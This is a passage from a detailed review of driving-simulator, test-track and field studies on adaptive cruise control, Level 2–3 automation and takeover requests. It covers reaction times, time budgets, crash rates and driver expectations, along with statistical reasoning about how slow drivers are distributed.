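How quickly drivers brake also depends on how urgent the situation looks. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), the car ahead braked suddenly, and drivers who had left a longer gap braked later. When only the steering was automated, the correlation between gap and reaction time was 0.93. Drivers with a longer gap had more time to brake, so a long reaction time does not by itself show inattention.

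An experiment in Iowa shows how slower braking can accompany greater safety. In *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, Seppelt, Lees and Lee had 16 people follow a car that repeatedly slowed down, sometimes more sharply than their ACC could brake. The participants also had to answer spoken questions about restaurants.

Drivers took 3.2 seconds to brake with adaptive cruise control (ACC), compared with 2.1 seconds when driving manually. But the time to collision when they braked was 7.4 seconds with ACC and 4.4 seconds in manual driving, because the ACC had already been slowing the car. There were no collisions with ACC engaged and eight in manual driving. This advantage disappeared when simulated rain kept the sensors from detecting the car ahead.

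The Iowa result seems to contradict the Swedish one, because weak braking protected the Iowa drivers but misled the Swedish drivers. The Iowa drivers met 11 braking events in three minutes of traffic and could learn how hard the ACC could brake, and weak braking gives extra time to drivers who know it is weak. The Swedish drivers had only seen the ACC brake hard enough.

A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found the same delay in drivers supervising a car with their hands off the wheel. They made their first evasive manoeuvre later than manual drivers and at a shorter time to collision.

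### A slow car and a red light

De Winter and colleagues found that drivers often missed failures at low speed, which should be easy to handle. In the first of their two experiments, 24 people drove through a simulated town in four sessions of about 12 minutes. In two of the sessions, the automation controlled speed and steering, either for the whole route or only around junctions.

At two red lights in each of these sessions, the automation slowed the car to 11 km/h and then switched off without warning 12 to 20 metres before the junction. A driver who did nothing would run the light about four to six seconds later. Ten of the 24 drivers ran at least one of these red lights when the automation worked only at junctions, and eight did when it worked throughout. Only four ran a red light when driving entirely by hand, although drivers then had to stop the car themselves at every red light.

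Yet the same people almost always reacted in time when a pedestrian or a dog walked into the road. In 96 such encounters, only one driver hit the pedestrian, and that driver had been controlling the speed by hand.

The red-light failure resembles the weak braking in Sweden. The car had already done most of what the driver expected, and nothing looked urgent. The change in engine sound was a clue only to drivers who knew what it meant. Rolling through a simulated red light at walking pace also carries little penalty, so some drivers may have noticed the failure and decided not to intervene.

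### Eyes on the object

None of these experiments could show whether the drivers who crashed had been looking at the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. In two of the experiments, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

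Pipkorn and colleagues re-analysed the videos of those 76 drivers and describe the event in more detail. The test car was a Volvo travelling at up to 70 km/h, and a safety driver in the back seat controlled it to imitate automation. The stationary car was a balloon. Drivers first saw the object from a crest 206 metres, or about 11 seconds, away. The vehicle ahead then hid it until about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

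Before the drive, the researchers had told all 76 drivers about the system's limits, and 60 had received classroom training. The researchers had mentioned objects in the lane as an example of when the driver would have to step in. During the drive, drivers got a reminder whenever they looked away for too long.

Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of them (30%) crashed. Of the 46 who could take their hands off, 12 (26%) crashed. The hands-on rule did not make drivers steer earlier either. Among the drivers who crashed, a third did not have their hands on the wheel before the object came into view or touch it afterward, about half never steered, and none braked.

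Drivers hit the balloon car about as often as the smaller bag (8 of 30 compared with 13 of 46), so they did not simply decide that a bag was harmless. The balloon car surprised drivers two seconds sooner than the bag did, but they did not steer significantly earlier.

### Not looking, not understanding, or expecting the car to act

These crashes help to distinguish three explanations that the experiments of the 1990s could not. A driver may not be looking at the road, may not know the system's limits, or may know them and still expect the car to act.

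Looking away from the road cannot by itself explain the test-track crashes, because all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. But it can be enough to cause a crash in other situations, as in a 2008 simulator experiment cited by De Winter and colleagues. The automation failed just before a curve while drivers were doing a task on a display, and all of them drove off the road. Looking away earlier may also contribute to crashes. Of the drivers who crashed on the test track, 70% had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They may have known less about what the car ahead was doing, or may have been relying on the automation all along.

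In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared ACC owners with people who had never used it. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator encountered a stationary vehicle in their lane, once while using ACC and once while driving manually. ACC raised the risk of a collision for both groups, despite the owners' experience with it. Among the owners, the safety margin was strongly related to how they expected ACC to respond to a stopped vehicle.

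Understanding the system's limits therefore matters, but more than a quarter of the test-track drivers crashed even though they had heard that the car might miss objects in the lane. A driver who remembers this must still recognise, within three seconds, that the car is missing a particular object.

The drivers' accounts support the third explanation. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they had to act themselves. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the object, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 30 who reported lower trust.

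Drivers gave these ratings after the event, which makes them weaker evidence. Someone who has just hit a car may well say "I thought it would brake", whatever they were thinking at the time. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not a cause. Of the drivers who avoided the object, 74% had also expected the car to act or been unsure whether it would. Most drivers started with a similar expectation, but those who avoided a crash gave it up sooner.

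The 2015 simulator study found no effect of trust on behaviour, but it measured trust in ACC as a whole. The test-track study measured drivers' trust in the car to handle one particular object, which is nearly the same as measuring whether they expected it to respond. A driver can trust ACC in general and still know that it will not respond to a stopped car.

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, turned this expectation into a mathematical model, and set it against a rival model in which drivers are simply less alert. In both, a driver collects evidence that braking is necessary and brakes when the total reaches 1:

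evidence added per second = *k* × (1 ÷ time to collision − 1 ÷ time to collision that the driver expects)

Here *k* is how strongly the driver responds to a closing gap. The researchers estimated a starting value of 2.7 from five earlier experiments on manual driving. With this value, a manual driver who expects the gap to stay the same brakes when it has shrunk to 69% of its original length. A driver who expects the ACC to brake waits until the gap is 69% of what a working ACC would have left before braking. A working ACC also lets the gap shrink as both cars slow down, so this driver brakes later than the manual driver.

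In the rival model, monitoring the ACC makes the driver less alert, so *k* falls. With *k* at the researchers' value of 1.1, the driver brakes only when the gap has shrunk to 40% of its original length.

The researchers tested both models in a simulator by making the ACC fail as the car ahead braked. Both models correctly predicted that drivers would brake later than with conventional cruise control, but drivers braked sooner than either model predicted. After the researchers adjusted the models to the data, both fitted the ACC results well. The expectation model needed fewer assumptions, because it predicted the average reaction times with ACC using the same values as for conventional cruise control. This slightly favours the expectation model, but drivers could be both less alert and waiting for the ACC to brake.

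The expectation model also fits the Swedish crashes. When an ACC brakes too weakly, the real gap departs slowly from the expected one, so the evidence takes longer to reach 1. A warning should shorten this delay by alerting the driver that the expectation is wrong. Pipkorn's thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), reports that nobody crashed in the same test-track event when an automated system had prompted the driver to take over beforehand.

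### What staging does to the results

A driver can be truly surprised only once, so Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues estimated their starting value only from the first emergency that each driver met in the five earlier experiments. Nilsson and colleagues gave each driver two failures and varied the order. This keeps the order from favouring one failure over another, but half of the results still come from drivers who had already seen the ACC fail. Drivers who met only one failure might have crashed more often.

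Repetition had a larger effect in the Delft and Southampton experiments. The researchers warned participants that the automation could fail at any time, and participants had to intervene about every three minutes. When a stop sign flashed up on the screen, drivers braked in about one second at every level of automation, much faster than the 3.5 seconds Young and Stanton found. These drivers were on guard, and several said they kept shadowing the controls. The results apply to a system that fails this often, which owners would probably switch off.

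Drivers also learn from failures. After encountering the stopped vehicle, the drivers in the 2015 study understood ACC better, although their trust in it did not change. The AAA Foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems) describes a simulator experiment in which people's understanding of ACC kept improving over four sessions that included situations it could not handle. An experiment that repeats a failure therefore tests drivers who know more about the system than most owners do.

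Other features of the experiments bias the results in the opposite direction. In the Swedish study, researchers showed drivers a successful stop minutes before the failed one, asked them to keep the ACC on, and disabled the accelerator pedal. They acknowledged that disabling the pedal may have made drivers feel less involved in controlling speed. On the test track, a researcher and a safety driver sat in the back seat, and participants may have assumed that neither would let the car hit anything dangerous.

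Because these influences act in opposite directions, the crash rates of 14%, 28% and 43% are not reliable estimates of the share of drivers who would crash on the road. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable because drivers in every group faced the same artificial conditions.

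## Experiments with a request to take over

The drivers who crashed on the test track mostly realised too late that they had to act themselves. A takeover request, a signal from the car to resume control, is meant to prevent this. Level 3 cars depend on it because their drivers are allowed to look away from the road. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments, most of them since 2015, on how quickly drivers respond to a request and how well they then drive.

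### From the request to steady driving

A driver playing a game on a tablet has to notice a request to take over before responding to it, which is harder if the car only shows an icon. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues describe an experiment with distracted drivers in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. When the request was purely visual, 95% of the responses came within 20.1 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds when the car used more than one kind of signal. The experiment had only 16 participants, so these figures depend on a few slow responses.

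The driver then looks up. In another experiment that Jarosch and colleagues review, drivers who had been doing a quiz looked at the road after 0.85 seconds on average. A car at this speed travels 28 metres in that time. The driver next moves their hands and feet. Drivers texting on a tablet fixed to the car touched the wheel after 1.33 seconds, and drivers holding the tablet after 1.78 seconds.

After taking hold of the wheel, the driver still has to understand the scene. Someone who has been steering probably knows whether there is a car in the next lane, but someone who has been playing a game has to check the mirrors. The driver then decides whether to brake, steer or do both, and acts. Steering and gaze take a while to return to normal afterwards.

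These steps overlap. A driver can brake before reaching the wheel, which may be why Jarosch and colleagues found that handheld devices delay steering more than braking. Researchers also disagree about which step takes longest. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites experiments in which the time to get hands and feet ready hardly varied, which suggests that the differences between situations come from thinking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

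Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control action. If there is no request, the clock starts at the critical event. Many researchers count an action as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, because smaller movements may be accidental. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car would reach the hazard or the limit of the system. Part of it has to remain for the manoeuvre itself:

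time left to act = time budget − takeover time

### An alarm at the last moment

*Is drivers’ situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* (Merat and Jamson, 2009) describes an early experiment at the University of Leeds, part of the European CityMobil project, that tested a warning given only after a conflict had begun. In a simulator, 39 people aged 23 to 63 drove an urban road, partly by hand and partly with automated speed and steering. The automated car held 64 km/h and stayed two seconds behind the car ahead. Drivers took their hands off the wheel but had to keep supervising. The researchers told them that the car could brake only gently, and that an alarm would sound if it needed to exceed its braking limit of about 2.5 m/s².

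The car ahead braked at 6 m/s² three times in each part of the drive. Drivers could see the reason about three seconds beforehand: a car pulling out of a side road, an oncoming car turning across the lane, or a traffic light changing to amber.

Manual drivers braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the car ahead. That is too quick to be a reaction to its brake lights alone, so many of them must have anticipated the braking. Drivers using automation braked after 1.9 seconds and came closer to a collision. Their shortest time to collision averaged 1.44 seconds, compared with 1.82 seconds for manual drivers.

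When a car pulled out of the side road, almost all drivers using the automation braked only after the alarm. At the traffic light, which was easier to see, 20 of the 39 did so. Merat and Jamson inferred that automation had reduced drivers' situation awareness, but added that drivers might have trusted the car too much.

The instructions may also explain the result. Drivers who know that the car will warn them have a reason to wait for the warning, even if they have seen the hazard. Level 3 allows drivers to wait for the request, so the car has to issue it early enough for them to take over.

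### Five seconds or seven

In 2013, Gold, Damböck and colleagues in Munich tested how early a request to take over must come (*Take over!*). They put 32 BMW employees with an average age of 28 in a moving simulator. Its automation drove at up to 120 km/h and overtook slower cars by itself. They told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen.

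After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed an accident in the lane. At the same moment, the car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half of the drivers had a time budget of five seconds and half had seven. Other employees encountered the same accident while driving manually, without a tone. The researchers excluded four automation users whose eye movements showed they had noticed the accident early.

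The average takeover times in the table come from *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, a later paper by the same team, Gold, Damböck and colleagues. Peak acceleration combines braking and steering forces, so a high value means a violent manoeuvre.

| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Automation users analysed | 15 | 13 |
| Average takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
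| Time left to act | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Average peak acceleration, automation users | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two extra seconds began to act 0.8 seconds later, which left them 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers with less time acted faster but generally worse. In the five-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers did not look over their shoulder before changing lane, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot.

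The seven-second group still manoeuvred about three times as violently as manual drivers. Lack of time cannot fully explain this. Manual drivers who saw the accident five seconds ahead first acted after 1.23 seconds, not counting one who had moved before it came into view. This left them 3.8 seconds, slightly less than the seven-second automation group had, yet they steered and braked half as hard. Gold and colleagues attribute the difference to automation users having to work out what was happening around them.

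This comparison is weak because it includes only five manual drivers. The difference in peak acceleration between the five-second and seven-second automation groups could also be due to chance. The experiment supports the claim that a takeover is harder than ordinary driving better than it supports any particular minimum warning time.

It has nevertheless influenced later practice. In *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson (2017) suggests that it inspired the seven-second budget in several later experiments, and interprets it as showing that drivers need at least seven seconds. But the Munich researchers wrote that the effects of automation were still observable at seven seconds. In an earlier experiment by Damböck and colleagues, which tested budgets of four, six and eight seconds, drivers no longer differed significantly from manual drivers at eight seconds. Regulators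 have since set legal minimums.

### Asking the driver only to watch

In their later paper, Gold and colleagues also tested a milder request, in which the car keeps driving but asks the driver to watch a situation it cannot reliably assess, such as a person standing beside the motorway. Drivers received this request six seconds before reaching the hazard. In two of six situations, a person stepped into the lane or construction equipment rolled into it two seconds after the request, which left drivers four seconds to respond.

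Drivers who were only watching did nothing in 10 of 33 cases, and those who had also put their hands on the wheel did nothing in 2 of 20. All the manual drivers analysed intervened. The hazard stopped just short of the car's path, so doing nothing did not cause a collision, but drivers could not have known this in advance.

The difference between the two automation groups is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also sorted drivers by what they did with their hands, because some ignored their instructions. More cautious drivers may have been more likely both to hold the wheel and to step in, in which case holding the wheel might not have helped.

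Among drivers who acted, those using automation did so 2.1 seconds after the hazard moved, compared with 1.7 seconds for manual drivers. Two seconds of watching thus brought reaction times close to those of manual drivers but did not make every driver act. Gold and colleagues thought that some expected the car to cope, as many drivers on the test track did. Unlike a request to take over, a request to watch lets drivers keep expecting this.

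### Taking over without time pressure

Eriksson argues that takeovers will typically happen without a hazard, when the car reaches the end of the roads on which it can drive itself, for example at a motorway exit, and that emergency experiments are a poor guide to designing these takeovers.

Eriksson and Neville Stanton therefore asked 26 people to take control in a simulator when there was no hazard ahead. The car drove at 113 km/h on a three-lane road. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked drivers either to resume control or to give it back, and they pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console. The researchers had told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. In one drive, they also read a magazine whenever the automation was on.

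| | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming control, no other task | 4.6 s | 2.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Resuming control while reading | 6.1 s | 3.2 s | 21.0 s |
| Giving control to the car, no other task | 4.2 s | 2.8 s | 23.9 s |

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the extra time drivers take without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what else they are doing. Drivers probably choose to take some of this time. The drivers took almost as long to give up control as to resume it, although giving it up does not require rebuilding their knowledge of the traffic. They may therefore have spent much of the 4.6 seconds finding a convenient moment and pressing the right button.

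Eriksson repeated the procedure with 12 drivers in a Tesla on two English motorways, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Drivers took a median of 3.1 seconds to resume control on the road, compared with 4.6 in the simulator. The slowest response took 15.4 seconds. The Tesla drivers could disengage the automation with the wheel, the brake or a stalk, and all had taken extended driver training, so the road may account for only part of the difference.

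Eriksson considers simulators valid for comparing conditions, partly because response times in the simulator and on the motorway correlated at 0.97, but not for predicting exact times. The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and any two lists sorted this way correlate positively. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on a motorway.

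### How long control takes to settle

Drivers can respond promptly and still drive badly for a while. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (*Transition to manual*, 2014) studied this with experienced drivers aged 28 to 67 who had already used the Leeds simulator and its automation in two earlier experiments. They analysed data from 37 drivers on a simulated motorway at 113 km/h.

In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, so drivers could learn to expect it. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver steered by hand for about a minute before the automation came back on. Eriksson points out that the car gave no advance request to take over, which makes this a harder test than a well-designed handover.

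The researchers divided the first minute of manual driving into five-second intervals and measured how much the car wandered in its lane and where drivers looked. When drivers could expect the switch, they kept their eyes on the road more steadily and, after about ten seconds, steered more steadily. But in both drives they needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, and a car at 113 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time.

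Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regain control better when they expect to have to. But the automation in the second drive switched off only when drivers had been looking away, so the comparison can't separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction. To separate them, researchers would have to switch the automation off unexpectedly while some drivers were watching the road.

The 35 to 40 seconds also apply to a motorway with gentle curves and no emergency. Drivers controlled the car throughout, though less precisely, so the figure is not a takeover time. It matters most when the driver has to do something demanding just after the request, such as merging through roadworks.

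A longer time budget seems to improve control as well as speed of response. Liang and colleagues report that a 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues also found that the time budget affects both takeover time and outcome. Drivers tend to overreact when the budget is tight, and they drive more steadily and have fewer accidents when it is longer. The benefit levels off once drivers have enough time to do everything that would help.

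### What makes takeovers slower or faster

The experiments differ so much that single results are hard to generalise. Zhang and colleagues collected 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, in which drivers had their hands and feet off the controls. The average takeover times for the 520 conditions tested ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

The table gives the average differences between conditions of the same experiment:

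| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
| Request that drivers can see coming* | 0.54 s faster |
| Any request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
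| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 s faster |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also correlated takeover times with conditions across all the experiments, and built a statistical model that combined both approaches. Urgency, handheld devices and visual tasks affected takeover time in the combined model too. In an urgent situation with an audible request and a visual task on a fixed screen, the model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Holding the device raises this to 2.71 seconds, and removing the urgency raises it to 3.43 seconds.

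A longer takeover time can be a sign of a better takeover, because a driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat a short average takeover time as a goal in itself. They also note that the averages make drivers with short time budgets look faster than they were, because a driver five seconds from an obstacle cannot record a takeover time of six seconds, and researchers left out drivers who never responded.

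The overall average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for an owner's first request, because people take over faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of them took over several times within an hour or so.

Tasks that occupy only the mind have less consistent effects. Jarosch and colleagues describe experiments in which a demanding conversation made no difference, and one in which drivers on a phone call braked faster than drivers with nothing to do. Conversation may distract drivers from the road but also keep them awake.

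Older people usually react more slowly in simple tests, yet Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, with no other task and little traffic, older drivers took over in 2.41 seconds and younger drivers in 2.58. In another, with a reading task and no urgency, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers 3.61. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and taking back control even when they don't strictly have to. They recommend testing people over 80, whom the experiments rarely include.

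### Why the average misleads

A time budget has to work for slow drivers, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how long they take. Takeover times are skewed because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but some people take very long. Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread grows with the average, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation across 397 conditions. Anything that slows the typical driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

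A calculation shows how much this matters. Assume, purely for illustration, that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that resembles the times Eriksson measured. If *m* is the average and *s* the standard deviation, the logarithm of the takeover time then follows an ordinary bell curve with

variance = ln(1 + *s*² ÷ *m*²) = ln(1.25) = 0.223

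mean = ln(*m*) − variance ÷ 2 = 1.099 − 0.112 = 0.987

The natural logarithms of the response times have a mean of 0.987 and a standard deviation of 0.472. The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is 2.03 standard deviations above the mean. About 2% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so about one driver in 50 would still not have acted after seven seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers 233 metres in that time.

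Drivers also need time to complete the manoeuvre. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h, so a driver has to start braking within 4.9 seconds to stop before the obstacle. The table gives the same calculation for that limit and for a slower group of drivers, such as people holding a device.

| Assumed average | Assumed standard deviation | Not acting within 4.9 s | Not acting within 7 s |
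|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.5 s | 10% | 2% |
| 4 s | 1.5 s | 23% | 4% |
| 4 s | 2 s | 25% | 8% |

When the average takeover time rises by a third and the spread rises with it, the share of drivers who miss the seven-second budget nearly quadruples. If only the average rose, the share would double. These shares are not crash rates, because some late drivers could still steer around the obstacle, and a real car might brake by itself if the driver did not respond.

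Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 and concluded that no fixed budget can suit such varied drivers and situations. They propose that the car predict how long this driver will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would then get an earlier request than one watching an empty road. If everyone gets a very long budget, drivers may take an early request for a false alarm or put off responding, as some did in the 1996 Iowa experiment. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows and then get worse, but they only sketch this curve and do not say where it peaks.

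Their proposal depends on predicting an individual's takeover time, which is hard for the same reason that fixed budgets fail. A camera can detect a tablet in a driver's hands, but it can't as easily detect whether the driver will hesitate. Sensor range also limits how early a car can warn of an obstacle. A car travelling at 120 km/h would have to recognise a stopped vehicle 333 metres away to give ten seconds' notice. Sensor range does not limit planned handovers in this way. Eriksson points out that a car with a map can locate a motorway exit well in advance, so a short warning there serves no purpose.

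### Alert volunteers and tired owners

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and found that many used convenience samples. Most of the studies that gave participants another task required them to do it, and only eight studies reported how many drivers crashed. Researchers therefore know much more about how fast volunteers respond than about how often they fail.

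Tests on public roads have produced shorter takeover times than simulator experiments. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and treat the difference as a warning about simulators. But manufacturers' test drivers have a different task from an owner who is reading a message at Level 3. Google's figure of 0.84 seconds, which Eriksson quotes, came from professionals whose job was to watch the car.

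Volunteers also arrive rested, know that something will happen and usually drive for less than an hour. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness or the length of the automated drive, because too few papers reported them. One pair of experiments, reviewed by Jarosch and colleagues, suggests that length matters. After 25 minutes of automated driving, people who had done a monotonous monitoring task took over as well as people who had done a quiz. After 50 minutes, the monitoring group braked later, at 2.33 seconds instead of 1.71. Four of them hit the obstacle, compared with two of the quiz group, but this difference could be due to chance.

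Owners may also be less willing to stop what they are doing. In another experiment in the same review, the researchers paid drivers for each text they finished and issued the request to take over when only a few characters remained. Drivers carried on with about 70% of the texts and took over with one hand on the wheel. However, drivers who chose their own activity responded faster than those who were assigned one, in 2.4 seconds rather than 3.

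Sleep is the hardest case for experiments of this kind. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extremely rare delays, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of a crash. A volunteer told to close their eyes is still waiting for the signal, which a driver who has fallen asleep may not hear.

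## Observation of drivers on ordinary roads

Researchers also study how people use automation when no failure has been staged. They lend volunteers cars with cameras and data loggers, or fit the equipment to the volunteers' own cars, and let them drive as usual. These studies last weeks or months, long enough for habits to form.

### Ten cars in Michigan

*Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test* (1998), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a test in which University of Michigan researchers lent ten Chrysler saloons with a prototype ACC to 108 drivers between July 1996 and September 1997. Of these drivers, 84 had a car for two weeks and 24 for five. In the first week, drivers could use only conventional cruise control. After that they had ACC, with a choice of three headways between about one and two seconds.

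This ACC could not apply the brakes. It slowed the car by closing the throttle and changing down a gear, which gave a deceleration of at most 0.7 m/s², less than a tenth of that in hard braking. It also ignored any vehicle moving at less than 30% of the car's own speed. Drivers therefore had to step in often.

The drivers still liked adaptive cruise control (ACC). They used it for more than half of the distance they drove above 56 km/h, although individual use ranged from under 20% to almost 100%. People in their sixties tended to use it most. The drivers covered about 56,000 km with ACC on without a crash.

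Koziol, Inman and colleagues evaluated the same data independently for the regulator. The table gives some of their averages from *Evaluation of the Intelligent Cruise Control System* (1999). Arterials are main roads with junctions and traffic lights.

| | Manual | Conventional cruise control | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headway, motorways | 1.7 s | 2.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Lane changes per 100 km, motorways | 19 | 7 | 8 |
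| Brake presses per 100 km, motorways | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Close calls per 100 km, motorways | 6.2 | about 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Close calls per 100 km, arterials | about 2 | over 5 | over 5 |

On motorways, drivers had about half as many close calls with ACC as in manual driving. They had equally few with conventional cruise control, which cannot detect other cars, probably because people switch on either system when traffic is light. *Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions* (Varotto, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2014) cites field tests in which drivers switched ACC off in dense traffic or before changing lanes. A data logger would count what followed as manual driving.

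The drop in braking is easier to attribute to ACC, because drivers braked less than half as often with it as with conventional cruise control. ACC also prevented very short gaps to the vehicle ahead. Its shortest setting was about one second, and people driving manually spent roughly a third of their time closer than that.

On arterials, ACC drivers had about two and a half times as many close calls as manual drivers, though 40% of the people who used ACC there had none and a third had very many. Koziol and colleagues did not consider this a general safety problem, because drivers used ACC for only about 6% of their time on arterials. Their reasoning may not apply to later systems, since the Michigan researchers expected drivers to use ACC more away from motorways if it could brake.

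### Waiting for the car to act

Above 89 km/h, Michigan drivers ended adaptive cruise control by pressing the brake in 73% of cases. When there was a vehicle ahead, their braking peaked at 1.7 m/s² on average, compared with 1.0 m/s² when they had been using conventional cruise control. Both figures are well below emergency braking. But in 10 to 15% of the cases in which drivers braked, the gap had already shrunk to half or less of their chosen headway.

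The NHTSA report's explanation is that a driver using conventional cruise control knows the car will not react to traffic, whereas a driver using ACC can wait to see whether it will. Koziol and colleagues reached a similar view after watching video of 41 of the most serious events, 20 of them with ACC. In the ACC events that worried the researchers, drivers seemed to wait for the system and then brake hard, though all of these drivers avoided a crash.

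This resembles Nilsson's explanation for the crashes into her simulated queue, and here it comes from people on their own journeys. However, the video camera pointed at the road ahead, so the evaluators could not see where drivers were looking. They inferred from questionnaires and the traffic scene that drivers were aware of the situation, but acknowledged that some may have been inattentive. Drivers responded to the brake lights of the car ahead about 0.3 seconds later with ACC than in manual driving, which would be expected under either Nilsson's explanation or inattention.

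Koziol and colleagues calculated that an ACC able to brake at 2 to 3 m/s² would have resolved all but the rarest of these events by itself. They also noted that drivers might then rely on the system too much to be ready for the rare event it could not handle. Most later ACC systems can brake, so today's owners have fewer occasions to practise stepping in than the Michigan drivers had.

### What drivers did with the freed attention

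The Michigan researchers acknowledged that they had not measured vigilance, so their evidence comes from what drivers told them. Drivers agreed slightly, with an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, that they felt more comfortable doing extra tasks, such as adjusting the radio, with ACC than in manual driving. A few enjoyed being able to look at the scenery.

One young mother had never felt comfortable turning to check on her baby while driving on a motorway. With adaptive cruise control (ACC) she was comfortable doing so, because she could feel the car slow down when the traffic slowed. She seemed surprised when an interviewer asked what would happen if ACC missed something while she was turned around. The system's benefit to her was real, but she also relied on it in situations that its sensor did not cover.

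Others reported the opposite effect. In answers to an open question, five people said ACC demanded more alertness, and seven said it made them more aware or attentive. Drivers also ranked ACC as the mode in which they drove most cautiously. Their longer gaps support that opinion, but their late braking counts against it.

### Two systems tested as one

The European project euroFOT, which began in 2008, studied ordinary drivers in Sweden, Germany, France and Italy using more than 900 cars and trucks with various assistance systems. About 100 of the cars had both ACC and forward collision warning, which alerts the driver when a crash with the vehicle ahead seems likely. Researchers compared three months of baseline driving with nine months in which drivers had the systems.

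Average headway on motorways rose by 16%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning systems can reduce harsh braking*. Headways shorter than half a second became 73% less common, and harsh braking 67% less common.

Either system could have produced these changes. ACC keeps a longer gap and starts slowing early, which reduces the need to brake hard. A collision warning can make a driver brake sooner, and it works even when ACC is off, as it was for about half of the motorway driving. The researchers treated the two systems as one function. To separate their effects, they would have needed some drivers with only ACC and others with only the warning. ACC probably accounts for part of the 67% reduction, because the Michigan drivers had no collision warning and still braked much less often, but the Michigan results don't show how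 large that part is.

The drop in harsh braking is consistent with the finding that Michigan drivers braked harder with ACC, because they also braked only a fifth as often as manual drivers. Even if each braking event were twice as likely to be harsh, harsh braking would still fall by 60%.

European drivers used ACC for 51% of their motorway driving, 31% of their rural driving and 19% of their town driving. The figure for towns suggests that the Michigan researchers were right to expect more use off the motorway, although the two studies classified roads differently.

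### Phones, food and hands off the wheel

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied what drivers do when the car also steers. They lent people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that drivers are meant to use with their hands on the wheel.

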